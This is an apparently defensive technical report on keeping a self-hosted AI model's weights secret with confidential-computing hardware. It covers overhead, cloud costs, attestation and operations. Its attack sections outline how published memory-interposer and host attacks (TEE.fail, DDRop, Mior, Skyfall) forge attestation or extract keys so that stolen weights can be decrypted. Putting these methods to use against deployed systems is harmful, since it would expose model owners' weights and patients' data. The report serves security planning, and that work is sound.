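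Wang and colleagues also report that the wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28% in tests with a fixed rate of requests. Mistral-7B received ten requests a second in those tests, but completed only about 1.5 a second in their other experiment. The increases therefore probably reflect a growing queue rather than a delay that users of a properly sized service would notice.

| Study | Hardware | Software | Throughput lost |
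|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | SGLang, patched | 1.5% to 3.6%, long answers |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, unpatched | 34% to 39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | SGLang, patched | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM, default scheduling | 13% to 28% under full load |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | TensorRT-LLM, early 2025 | About 26% to 39%, converted |
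| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Google Cloud | Not named | 15.0% and 17.5%, converted |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Azure | vLLM | 4.4% to 7.5% |

### Running a small model without a GPU

A small model can also run on an ordinary processor inside a confidential virtual machine, with no GPU to protect. Chrapek and colleagues, who had support from Intel, ran Llama 2 this way on Intel servers. With TDX on a single processor, throughput was 5.5% to 10.7% lower than on a bare machine. Part of that loss came from the virtual machine itself, which lowered throughput by 1.8% to 5.4% even without TDX.

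Spreading the model over both processors in a server raised the loss to between 12% and 24%. The hardware encrypts data that moves between the processors, and TDX ignored instructions to keep each processor's data in its own nearby memory. The 70-billion-weight version needed both processors and took longer than the 200 milliseconds per token that roughly matches reading speed.

Settings can affect speed far more than encryption does. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed an image-recognition program on a two-core TDX machine. The program took 348 milliseconds when idle virtual processors halted and returned control to the hypervisor, and 32 milliseconds when they kept checking for work.

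Chrapek and colleagues compared costs using Google's spot prices, which are discounted rates for machines that Google can take back. When Llama 2 7B handled one request at a time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX processor. The two cost about the same when handling 128 requests together. Longer prompts also favour the GPU. In one test with four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% cost advantage for the processor into a 10% disadvantage. A clinic that uses a small licensed model a few times an hour might therefore save money by leaving out the GPU, but this would be impractical for a 229-billion-weight model.

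### Loading the weights

The weights cross the encrypted connection to the GPUs once, when the model starts. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for this connection, about 10 GB per second in one place and 3.5 in another, and don't explain the difference. Without encryption it carries 51.6. If each of eight GPUs receives its own share of the 115 GB model, or 14.4 GB, the transfer takes:

| Speed per GPU | All eight GPUs load at once | One after another |
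|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 0.3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10 GB/s, encrypted | 1.4 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s, encrypted | 4.1 seconds | 33 seconds |

Loading GPUs in parallel should work, because each GPU has its own encrypted session. Large files seem more likely to reach the higher speed. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB per second on a B300. Asad and Grunseid got close to 10 GB per second only when they sent data in pieces of several megabytes, and 4.9 GB per second with 256 KB pieces.

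In practice, software makes loading much slower than this. Loading a 63 GB model onto one B300 in confidential mode took Yin and Wang 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader, 36 seconds with a faster one, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they had tuned for confidential mode. They don't say how long the default loader takes with confidential mode off, so encryption may account for only a small part of the 287 seconds.

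Decrypting the owner's package adds time, but a single processor core can decrypt nearly 14 GB per second, so it would finish the 115 GB in about 8 seconds. Reading from a slow disk could easily take longer than all the cryptography. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a listing for Azure's confidential H100 machine, gives a combined read speed of 244 MiB per second for attached disks. At that speed, reading a 63 GB model takes about four minutes.

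A server that runs the same model for weeks can ignore this overhead, but it becomes serious when several models take turns on one GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped three models of 7 to 8 billion weights in and out of an H100. The ordinary machine completed 45% to 70% more requests, so the confidential one had 31% to 41% lower throughput. Once loaded, each model ran equally fast on both machines. A hospital that licenses several models would do better to give each its own GPU, or to choose models small enough to fit in one GPU's memory together.

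The same problem affects long conversations. Inference servers keep a record of the text they have already processed, called the KV cache, and sometimes move it to CPU memory to free space on the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode lengthened the wait for the first token after such a move from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off asynchronous scheduling brought the wait back down to 413 milliseconds.

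### Start-up and traffic between servers

None of these studies timed the whole start-up, from launching the confidential virtual machine through attestation and key release to the first answer. Asad and Grunseid left out start-up and attestation. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens only once, so it doesn't slow individual requests. But the delay matters to an owner who needs to restart a failed machine quickly or add machines during a busy hour.

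Published measurements cover some parts of the startup time. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports 8.3 seconds to attest the platform and 15.6 seconds to attest the model. Its comparisons imply that the confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot, against 6.5 for an ordinary one. Schambach and colleagues needed only 1.16 seconds to attest a processor and a GPU, but their verifier was on the same machine and skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware couldn't pass. A reasonable guess is that a confidential machine needs less than a minute before it can begin loading weights, plus the time the owner's key service takes to respond.

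None of them measured a large model spread over several confidential servers either. GPUs in ordinary clusters can send data straight to the network card. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. Tensor parallelism would probably be too slow to use over such a link. For now, an owner is better off choosing hardware that can hold the whole model inside one protected environment.

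### What cloud providers charge

Azure charges nothing extra for confidential computing on an H100 in at least one region. The confidential machine costs $6.98 an hour in East US 2, and CloudPrice's *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* gives the same price for the ordinary version. The customer gets slightly less for the money, since the confidential machine lacks accelerated networking and its disks handle 30,000 operations a second instead of 100,000. In two other US regions, the confidential machine costs $7.89 an hour.

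Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.98 an hour for each H100, plus small amounts for processors and memory, which comes to about $1.10 an hour for a machine with one GPU. Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* implies that the same machine without confidential computing costs about $10.90 an hour, so the surcharge is about 10%. Holori's figure may be unreliable, because it assumes a spot discount of 6%, while Google says its spot discounts are at least 60%.

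The two H100 studies used these same machine types, so their measured speed losses can be combined with the prices. On Azure, where prices are equal, the losses that Chrapek and colleagues measured make each token cost 5% to 8% more in confidential mode. On Google Cloud, the surcharge and the losses that Wang and colleagues measured make each token cost about 29% to 33% more. Better software might narrow that gap considerably, but it won't remove the surcharge.

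### A budget for 100 GPUs

If a service needs 100 GPUs without protection, the number it needs in confidential mode is 100 divided by the share of throughput that remains. At an overhead of 3.6%, that is 100 ÷ 0.964, or 104 GPUs after rounding up. The table shows the cost of running the additional GPUs all year at Azure's price of $6.98 an hour. B200s cost more than H100s, so the added cost would be higher for a Blackwell service.

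| Overhead | GPUs needed | Additional cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6%, patched software on eight B200s | 104 | $0.24 million |
| 17.5%, Qwen3-30B on an H100 | 122 | $1.3 million |
| 35%, unpatched software on a B200 | 154 | $3.3 million |

A surcharge like Google's applies to every GPU, including the original 100. With 104 GPUs at 10% above the normal price, the bill rises by about 14%, mostly because of the surcharge.

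Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for a single-H100 service until the owner has tested it with real requests. That seems a sensible starting point for any untuned service. The top row of the table uses 50 fewer GPUs than the bottom row, which saves about $3 million a year. An owner planning at this scale should therefore test its own model with patched software before deciding how many GPUs to rent.

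## Attacks on the hardware, and the vendors' answers

The GPUs in that budget protect the weights only if the processors beside them do not leak secrets and sign truthful attestation reports. Between September 2025 and November 2026, academic researchers repeatedly broke one or both of these protections on Intel and AMD processors. Some attacks required a few minutes of physical access to an opened server. Others required only control of the host's software and firmware, which a customer running its own machines already has.

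### Tampering with the memory

Someone who can open a server can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to record or disturb the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, so what the attacker can learn or change depends on what the encryption guarantees.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that the team had disclosed in October 2025. They recorded memory traffic with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attack works because Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP always produce the same ciphertext for the same value at the same address. Suppose a program uses a secret key four bits at a time and fetches one of 16 stored values for each group of bits. An observer who has learned what each of the 16 looks like when encrypted can recognise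 them in the recorded traffic and work out the key without decrypting anything.

The researchers used this method to extract the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation signatures, and they needed to observe only one signing operation. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked, on any computer.

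NVIDIA's GPU check failed as a result. The researchers presented a genuine GPU report from someone else's machine as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They didn't have to break into a GPU, because the processor's report, which is supposed to show which machine the GPU belongs to, was false. Having the processor sign the GPU's evidence, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do, wouldn't help against someone who can forge the processor's signature.

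On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program running inside a CVM. AMD's option for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was on, but it did not stop the attack because the interposer reads the memory modules directly. The researchers did not extract AMD's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* names SGX and TDX as designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it.

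An earlier attack, HyperTheft (2024), extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory, according to Unmitigated Risk. A forged attestation report is more convenient for a thief, because the owner's key service then releases the key that decrypts the complete, exact weights file.

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM, which other researchers disclosed a few weeks earlier, changes what the processor reads. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM device behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker chooses. It defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP because neither could detect that the data had come from the wrong location. The attack works only on DDR4 memory, not the newer DDR5.

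*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes an attack that works on DDR5. The parts cost $159 per device in batches of ten. The attack uses an interposer that makes the memory ignore a write, so the old contents stay in place. The processor can decrypt the old data correctly but cannot detect that it should have been replaced, because the encryption does not guarantee *freshness*.

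On an Intel server, this is enough to forge a measurement:

1. The TDX Module, Intel's trusted firmware, sets up a new address table for the attacker's own CVM and writes blank entries into it.
2. The interposer discards those writes. Entries that the attacker prepared earlier remain in the table.
3. These entries give the CVM access to memory that should be closed to it, including the record of its own launch measurement.
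4. The attacker replaces that measurement with the one for the approved software, and the processor signs a report containing it.

In this attack, a genuine, fully updated chip signs a false attestation report, so a program that copies weights can pass for the owner's inference server without anyone stealing a key.

The researchers also attacked someone else's CVM. They corrupted its settings until debugging turned on, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, then copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings. The victim's attestation showed nothing unusual. This attack works only in TDX's default memory mode. A stronger mode with a cryptographic integrity check prevents it, but attackers can still forge the measurement of their own CVM. DDRop can also interfere with a CVM's memory on AMD machines, but the researchers forged the measurement on TDX. The Hacker News'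 *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, while earlier attacks had only read data from it.

### Attacks from the host

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that don't involve an interposer. Both were published in November 2026.

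Mior, by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with the server during start-up, when AMD's security processor fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The team diverted some of those writes to a graphics card under its control. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the table was never filled in, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the ownership records. The team switched on debugging for a CVM that had it disabled, and read and changed the CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team gave a malicious CVM the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's processor signed the false measurement.

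The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and a plug-in device such as the graphics card. An intruder in a large cloud would find it hard to gain control of all three, but a hospital with its own servers already has it. The team tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135, and thinks the two previous generations may be affected.

Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks the values in a CVM's registers. The hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the CVM's saved state, and the processor doesn't clear that state as usual. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. A model owner's data key is the same kind of secret, particularly where the weights are on an encrypted volume. The team made the recovery easier by changing the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was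 in the registers. A real attacker would have to stop the CVM at the right moment from outside, which the team says a known technique can do.

AMD treats both as flaws to repair. It lists new security-processor firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. Customers get these fixes through BIOS updates from their server manufacturers. In mid-November, AMD still planned to send manufacturers the Skyfall update that month and the Mior update in December.

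A model owner can require the fixed versions in its release policy. AMD's signing key changes with the version, so an old version can't easily pass for a new one. But requiring the fix immediately shuts out every customer whose server maker hasn't shipped it, and delaying the requirement leaves the model's decryption key exposed to an attack whose details are public.

Similar attacks preceded Mior. The Hacker News (2025) reported on RMPocalypse, in which a single write to the ownership table undermined SEV-SNP. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used software alone to corrupt the same start-up process and forge attestation reports. AMD fixed both flaws, but neither fix covers Mior. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) attacked a different part of AMD's processors, also from software. Intel has had software flaws too, including insecure storage of sensitive information in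 the TDX Module, which it listed in an August 2026 advisory. An owner who switches from AMD to Intel to avoid Mior would be exposed to DDRop's forged measurements.

| Attack | Access needed | What was missing | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Open server | Encryption that varies with each write | None planned |
| Battering RAM | Open server with DDR4 memory | A check that data comes from the right address | An integrity mode on newer Intel processors |
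| DDRop | Open server once, briefly; control of the host | A check that data is current | The same Intel mode blocks part of it |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | A check that start-up writes reached the real memory | Firmware due to reach server makers in December 2026 |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Clean-up after a failed start | Microcode due to reach server makers in November 2026 |

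The attacks in the last two rows will matter less as customers install the updates. Those in the first three work on fully updated hardware, so customers can't use a version number to tell whether a machine is safe from them.

### Why one forged report is enough

Every customer of a self-hosted model receives the same weights. The AI company's release policy for the hospital doesn't restrict where the machine is or who can open it. Someone who forges one acceptable report, on a server anywhere in the world, can therefore obtain a data key, decrypt the model and keep it.

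The thief also needs the encrypted package and a login that the key service accepts. A licensed customer has both, and a thief can become one by setting up a company and buying a licence. An outsider can instead target the most careless of the owner's 200 customers.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a very similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX. They recorded the memory traffic of one machine and recovered its private key for receiving secrets. That gave them the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. They could have forged a report, but they didn't need one.

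The risk also grows with sales. If each site has an independent probability *p* of a successful theft in a year, the probability of at least one theft among *n* sites is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5%, that is about 5% for 10 sites and 63% for 200. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and it must differ enormously between a regulated bank and a company founded to get hold of the model. Thefts may not be independent either, since the designs for DDRop's interposer are public and a method that works at one site will work at others.

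An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that relies on TEEs, makes the same point about networks in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. If several operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer, so adding operators makes the result more reliable. But it also makes a secret harder to protect, because the secret can leak from any operator that holds it.

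Using a separate data key for each customer does not answer this argument, because every package contains the entire model and a thief needs to open only one.

A list of approved chips works much better, and it also guards against diverted connections. *TEE Anchor* points out that the list protects even against a stolen attestation key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. A thief who extracts a key from a second-hand server can impersonate only that server, which isn't on the list.

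A list can't keep out a customer whose own chips are on it. The hospital could attack its registered server and forge a report that carries the right chip identifier. It could also leave the report alone, let the genuine software start, and record the private key that the CVM uses to receive the data key, much as Chuang and colleagues did on Secret. With a list, a theft could happen only in the customers' own 200 server rooms, rather than on any compatible server in the world. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves many places where a theft could happen.

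### "Out of scope"

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope for SEV-SNP and announces no mitigation. Discussing Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel (2025) explains that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering or the replay of old data. It recommends the integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and adds that anyone relying on a machine should understand how well its owner protects it.

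Intel had a sound engineering reason to give up some protection. Its earlier SGX for personal computers prevented replay and repeating ciphertext, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version covers up to 1 TB. A 115 GB model wouldn't fit in the older design, and even its encrypted chunks would have to pass through a few at a time. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so the processors now in service will keep the weakness until someone replaces them.

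The position is also reasonable in practice for a large cloud provider, which guards its buildings and would suffer enormous harm if an employee were caught stealing from customers. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the Ritual essay, goes further, calling it a mistake to design systems as if customers didn't have to trust the host at all. In her view, the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

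The hospital's case is different, because the party the owner wants to keep out has the server in its own basement. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers expect the operator to provide the physical security, while many of their customers buy the technology so that they don't have to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar objection on behalf of cloud customers, and list ways to get the brief access that DDRop requires: a dishonest technician, a tampered memory module that arrives with the server, or an order from the authorities.

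The critics are right on this point about self-hosted models, and the chip makers hardly dispute it, since their own documents state what their protections exclude. The problem arises when a vendor builds a product on these processors and doesn't mention the exclusion in its promise. Fortanix, for example, promises to shut out every insider. Yet Intel credits two people at Fortanix with reporting a possible attack, in which an interposer replays old memory, almost a year before DDRop, so the company knew that physical access might defeat the hardware underneath its product.

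### Showing who holds the machine

If the chips can't withstand attacks by whoever has physical control of them, the model's owner needs to know who that is. Ordinary attestation doesn't identify them. According to the Ritual essay, anyone can boot the firmware that Google publishes for its confidential machines on a server at home, and the resulting TDX report looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

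When the essay appeared, the large clouds differed in whether they signed attestations for their machines. AWS signs its Nitro attestations. Azure's include a certificate from Microsoft, but the processor then measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's system. Google signed no statement for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, though its Confidential Space service issues signed tokens. Hosting companies that rent out whole servers, such as OVH, offered nothing comparable.

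Intel's answer is the *Platform Ownership Endorsement* (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, sets out the format. A cloud provider collects the identifiers of its Intel machines and signs a statement for each. When one of these machines requests a model's key, the verifier compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the statement. If they match, the policy can use the provider's name. Intel supplies open-source programs for creating and checking the statements.

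A POE is only as reliable as its signer, who need not be the machine's owner, and the model owner has to decide which signers to accept. No one can cancel an individual POE, and Intel's program makes each one valid for five years unless the signer chooses otherwise. If a cloud company sold a server three years into that period, a valid POE would still place the machine with the cloud company for another two years. Bronk and colleagues recommend resetting the machine's identity when it is sold or transferred, which makes the old POE useless, but the model owner has to trust the seller to do it. POEs also cover only Intel's processors.

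AMD has had something similar since 2023. An AMD processor normally signs its reports with a key unique to that chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative, the VLEK, which AMD creates for a cloud provider, with the provider's name in the certificate. AWS uses the VLEK on machines that several customers share, according to its *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*. On hardware reserved for one customer, AWS uses the chip's own key, so the certificate doesn't name AWS. Azure and Google also use per-chip keys, according to documentation by the vendor enclaive.

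The VLEK shows that a machine belongs to a company's fleet, but not which building it is in. AMD intends it for cloud providers, so a hospital or a small host can't get one. It also concentrates the risk, because all of a provider's machines with the same processor family and firmware version share one VLEK. None of the attacks described here obtained one, but an attacker who did could sign reports on behalf of all of those machines until AMD revoked the key.

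Two different efforts share the name "Proof of Cloud". The paper *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a CVM's attestation to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. This prevents an attacker from combining a report from one machine with a location from another. The researchers built the system on Intel servers at Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which can't record measurements after start-up in the way the design needs.

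Their method assumes an honest data centre, on the grounds that a provider's reputation is worth more to it than anything it could steal. It also depends on the TPM, which often has its own connection on the circuit board. An attacker can use an interposer on that connection too, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes a way for data centres to defend it.

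Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance check in person that a given chip is at a given provider, and record the result in a shared register. The provider doesn't have to sign anything, but visiting every processor is slow, and a visit shows only where the chip was on that day. When the Ritual essay appeared, the register had no public interface for looking up a machine, and the more automated levels in the Alliance's plan weren't running.

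*TEE Anchor* is the simplest of these proposals. Any organisation can issue its own certificates for the chips it manages, and the verifier checks the certificate after the usual attestation. In tests this added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a signed report from a TPM. It works with Intel and AMD processors and is also designed for Arm's. The organisation can withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a server or discovers a break-in, which POE doesn't allow. *TEE Anchor* is still a prototype, and its threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and hardware tampered with before delivery.

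All of these measures help a model owner that rents machines from a cloud. They keep the key from a forger using their own server, and make the provider answerable for physical security in its building. They do very little for the owner whose model runs at the hospital, because an accurate statement of ownership would only confirm that the machine belongs to the hospital.

### Guards, cages and seals

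The remaining option is to control who can touch the server. The Ritual essay describes six layers of physical security at Google's data centres, including armed guards and biometric locks. An attacker would have to bring equipment past all of them, install it in the right machine and, for TEE.fail, come back for the data, and several people might notice. But once the equipment is in place, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and DDRop needs only one short visit before the attacker can do the rest remotely. Because the attacks need so little time at the server, guards have to watch technicians as closely as visitors.

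The companies that host the servers also can't refuse a lawful order, so proof that a respectable company holds the machine doesn't help if a government compels that company to give access. The US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the essay. These letters demand records and usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Other governments have their own powers, so an owner that ships a valuable model abroad should assume that the authorities there could get physical access to the server.

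When a model runs on a customer's premises, the model's owner can ask for the hardware to be kept in a locked cage, with the only key held by a third party, or choose a system that the vendor's own staff operate, as with AWS's AI Factories. The third party then fills the role that a cloud provider has elsewhere. The customer still owns the building, has plenty of time to attempt an attack, and may control the cameras.

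A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it. Seals are cheap and may deter a customer with a reputation to lose, especially if the contract sets a large penalty for breaking one, but they can't recover stolen weights. A *tamper-responding* enclosure, like the casing of some hardware security modules, erases its keys when someone breaks in, which is the protection needed against this threat. Building one around a GPU server is much harder than around a small module, because the server needs a lot of cooling and technicians must be able to replace failed parts. Either kind works only if someone trustworthy inspects the memory modules before closing it, since a tampered module could already be inside.

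The table compares how well the measures protect against three kinds of thief: an outsider with their own server, an employee of the data centre that hosts the model, and a customer that hosts its own copy of the model.

| Measure | Outsider's own server | Data-centre employee | Customer hosting the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data key per customer | Doesn't stop a forged report | No | No |
| List of approved chips | Yes | No | No |
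| POE | Yes, for Intel | No | No; it names the customer as owner |
| VLEK | Yes, for AMD at a participating cloud | No | Not available |
| Proof of Cloud | Yes, where available | No | No |
| TEE Anchor | Yes | No | No |
| Guards or a locked cage | Only with a list of approved chips | Makes theft harder | Only if someone else controls access |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Only with a list of approved chips | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works |

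A model owner that rents from a cloud should require a strict minimum firmware version and proof of who runs the machine. It can then rely on the provider's guards to prevent physical attacks. An owner that ships its model to customers should register every chip and release the key only to registered chips. For its most valuable model, it should also require that someone other than the customer controls the room where the server runs. If the customer refuses, the owner is trusting the customer not to open the server, and should write the contract and choose which model to ship with that in mind.

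## Running the service, and what encryption leaves exposed

The hospital's servers may run the model for years after they receive their key. In that time drivers need patching, machines crash, and the people who control the keys change jobs. A customer can also learn a lot about the model from its answers without touching the protected memory.

### One security update

Suppose NVIDIA publishes a driver that closes a security hole. The driver is part of the image from which the confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts, so the AI company has to build a new image. Its hash begins with b5d0, where the old one began with 7c1e. A careful update then goes like this:

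1. The company tests the new image on its own hardware and records the measurement. On AMD machines the measurement also depends on the number of virtual processors, so a customer with two sizes of CVM needs two reference values.
2. A second employee rebuilds the image, checks that the hash matches, and approves adding b5d0 to the release policy. For now, 7c1e stays on the list.
3. The hospital restarts one server with the new image and confirms that it gets its key and answers normally.
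4. The hospital restarts the other servers a few at a time, so that its staff always have a working model.
5. When the release log shows that every server has fetched its key with b5d0, the company removes 7c1e.

| Hashes the policy accepts | Server on the old image | Server on the new image |
|---|---|---|
| 7c1e only | Gets the key | Locked out, although it is the safer machine |
| 7c1e and b5d0 | Gets the key | Gets the key |
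| b5d0 only | Locked out | Gets the key |

Locking out good machines is the easier mistake to notice, but noticing it can take a while. If the company removes 7c1e before step 4 is complete, servers still on the old image keep working, because a running server doesn't need its key again. If a power cut restarts the whole room weeks later, those servers will be refused their keys and won't be able to resume service.

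Forgetting step 5 harms only the model's owner. In the resulting attack, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", the hospital keeps a copy of the old image and starts it months later. The image passes attestation because nobody has altered it, and it receives the key. The attacker then uses the vulnerability, which the driver's release notes may describe, to run commands where the decrypted weights are held.

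With 200 customers, some will always be late installing updates. In NVIDIA's division of labour, the platform operator handles firmware and change control, while the key-release authority keeps the reference values, so neither can finish an update alone. The contract should therefore specify how many days a customer has before the old version stops working. It should also cover processor firmware, which the hospital gets through its server maker and may receive late.

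An owner can avoid keeping long lists of hashes by accepting any image that carries the owner's signature and a recent enough version number. This makes lockouts less likely, but anyone who steals the signing key can approve a program that copies the weights, and no new entry will appear in the policy to warn anyone.

### Repairing a machine that nobody may look inside

Engineers usually investigate a slow or crashing program by looking at its memory and timing each step. Confidential mode deliberately blocks much of this. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still starts but turns off GPU tracing so that it can't leak protected memory. Confidential mode also restricts the GPU's usual timers, because exact timings can reveal secrets, and these timers sometimes return negative values. Software that tunes itself by timing several methods and keeping the fastest may therefore choose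 a slower one.

Putting the GPU in debug mode brings back the detailed timings, but the owner's policy doesn't allow a machine in debug mode to receive the key. This restriction is necessary because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside it too. The company's engineers can instead keep a matching server in their own building and try to reproduce the fault there with invented prompts. That works for most faults, though some may appear only with the hospital's real documents.

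Crash dumps create a conflict between the company and the hospital. A dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved so that engineers can see what went wrong. For an inference server, it could contain the data key, some of the weights and several patients' records. The hospital gets the company's secrets if the image writes the dump to the hospital's disk, while encrypting the dump for the company gives it the patients' records. The safest choice is to turn off full dumps and send a short report with the software version, an error code and the name of the function that failed. Support will be slower, and for many faults engineers will only be able to restart the machine.

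### When the key service is down

If the owner's key-release service fails, servers that are already running keep working, but any that restart can't load the model. A short outage therefore does little harm unless it coincides with a crash, an update or a busy hour when the hospital wants to add machines.

Owners who require the software to renew its permission to run at regular intervals have to plan more carefully for outages. If each permission lasts six hours and a server requests the next one only when the current one expires, a one-minute outage at that moment can stop it. A server that renews every three hours can survive any outage of up to three hours. Longer permissions make the service more reliable, but they also let customers keep using the model for longer after their licence ends.

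For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. A thief with a stolen administrator login would then have little time to use it. But after every unplanned restart, the model would be unavailable until someone connected the service. A hospital that relies on the model in its emergency department would therefore need a spare server with the weights already loaded.

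An air-gapped site, which has its own key service, doesn't depend on the internet, but nearly everything else about updates becomes harder.

| | Online release | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| What stops a restart | A failure of the network or the owner's service | A failure of the local key service |
| Approving a new version | The owner changes the policy in minutes | Someone carries in a signed policy |
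| Withdrawing an old version | Takes effect at the next key request | Takes effect when the site installs the new policy |
| Lists of revoked chips | Current | As old as the last delivery |
| Record of key releases | The owner sees each one | The owner sees them at the next visit |

The site also decides when to let the courier in, so a customer planning to exploit an old image could postpone the delivery that withdraws it. The owner can prevent this by making each policy expire, for example after 90 days, so that a site without a new policy loses access to the key. The local service then needs a clock that the customer can't turn back, such as one inside a hardware security module that only the owner administers.

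### Thefts that leave the hardware intact

Besides the inference server, the CVM contains the Linux kernel, container tools and libraries such as PyTorch, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any of them endangers the weights. An attacker could exploit such a flaw through prompts and files from users, or through replies to the CVM's own requests, which the host carries. When the CVM looks up a network address or contacts the key service, an attacker who controls the host can send back a malformed answer designed to exploit a bug in the program reading it. The owner can reduce the danger by removing every unnecessary program and open port from the image.

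Logs can leak secrets without any attacker. If the software printed the data key at start-up, the key would go to whatever system collects the hospital's logs. NVIDIA trusts the platform operator to keep sensitive content out of logs, but here the owner wants to keep that content from the operator. The approved software itself should therefore log only the fields that both sides have agreed on.

The owner's key administrators can also leak the weights. Two-person approval of policy changes guards against this only if it also covers changes to the list of approvers. The second person has to rebuild the image independently rather than just read the request, because nobody can tell a harmless hash from a dangerous one by reading it. The owner should also compare the log of key releases with the restarts it expects, and call the hospital about any release that doesn't match a reported restart.

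If an attacker has taken over the machine that builds the image, both employees may approve a program with a hidden flaw, and the hardware will then attest to it correctly. An outside auditor who builds the image on separate equipment can catch this, but only if every step of the build is reproducible: compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the final image. Where a step isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using tools that compare the finished program with its source code, though this takes more work and gives less certainty.

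Limits on outgoing traffic can slow a theft that the other controls have missed. Based on Asad and Grunseid's measurements, a server with eight B200 GPUs could generate about 4,840 tokens a second with the 115 GB model. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 1.7 GB of text a day. A limit of 2 GB a day would therefore allow normal use, but copying the weights would take at least 57 days.

The limit on outgoing traffic has to be enforced somewhere the thief doesn't control. In a cloud or a vendor-run system, the operator can enforce it on the network. At the hospital, the network belongs to the customer, and a limit inside the CVM fails once someone has taken over the CVM. Outgoing limits on the hospital's network mainly protect the hospital, by stopping the company's software from sending patient records back to the company. Even there, someone has to keep the list of permitted destinations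 short and current, because data can still leave through entries left over from an old version of the software.

### Learning a model from its answers

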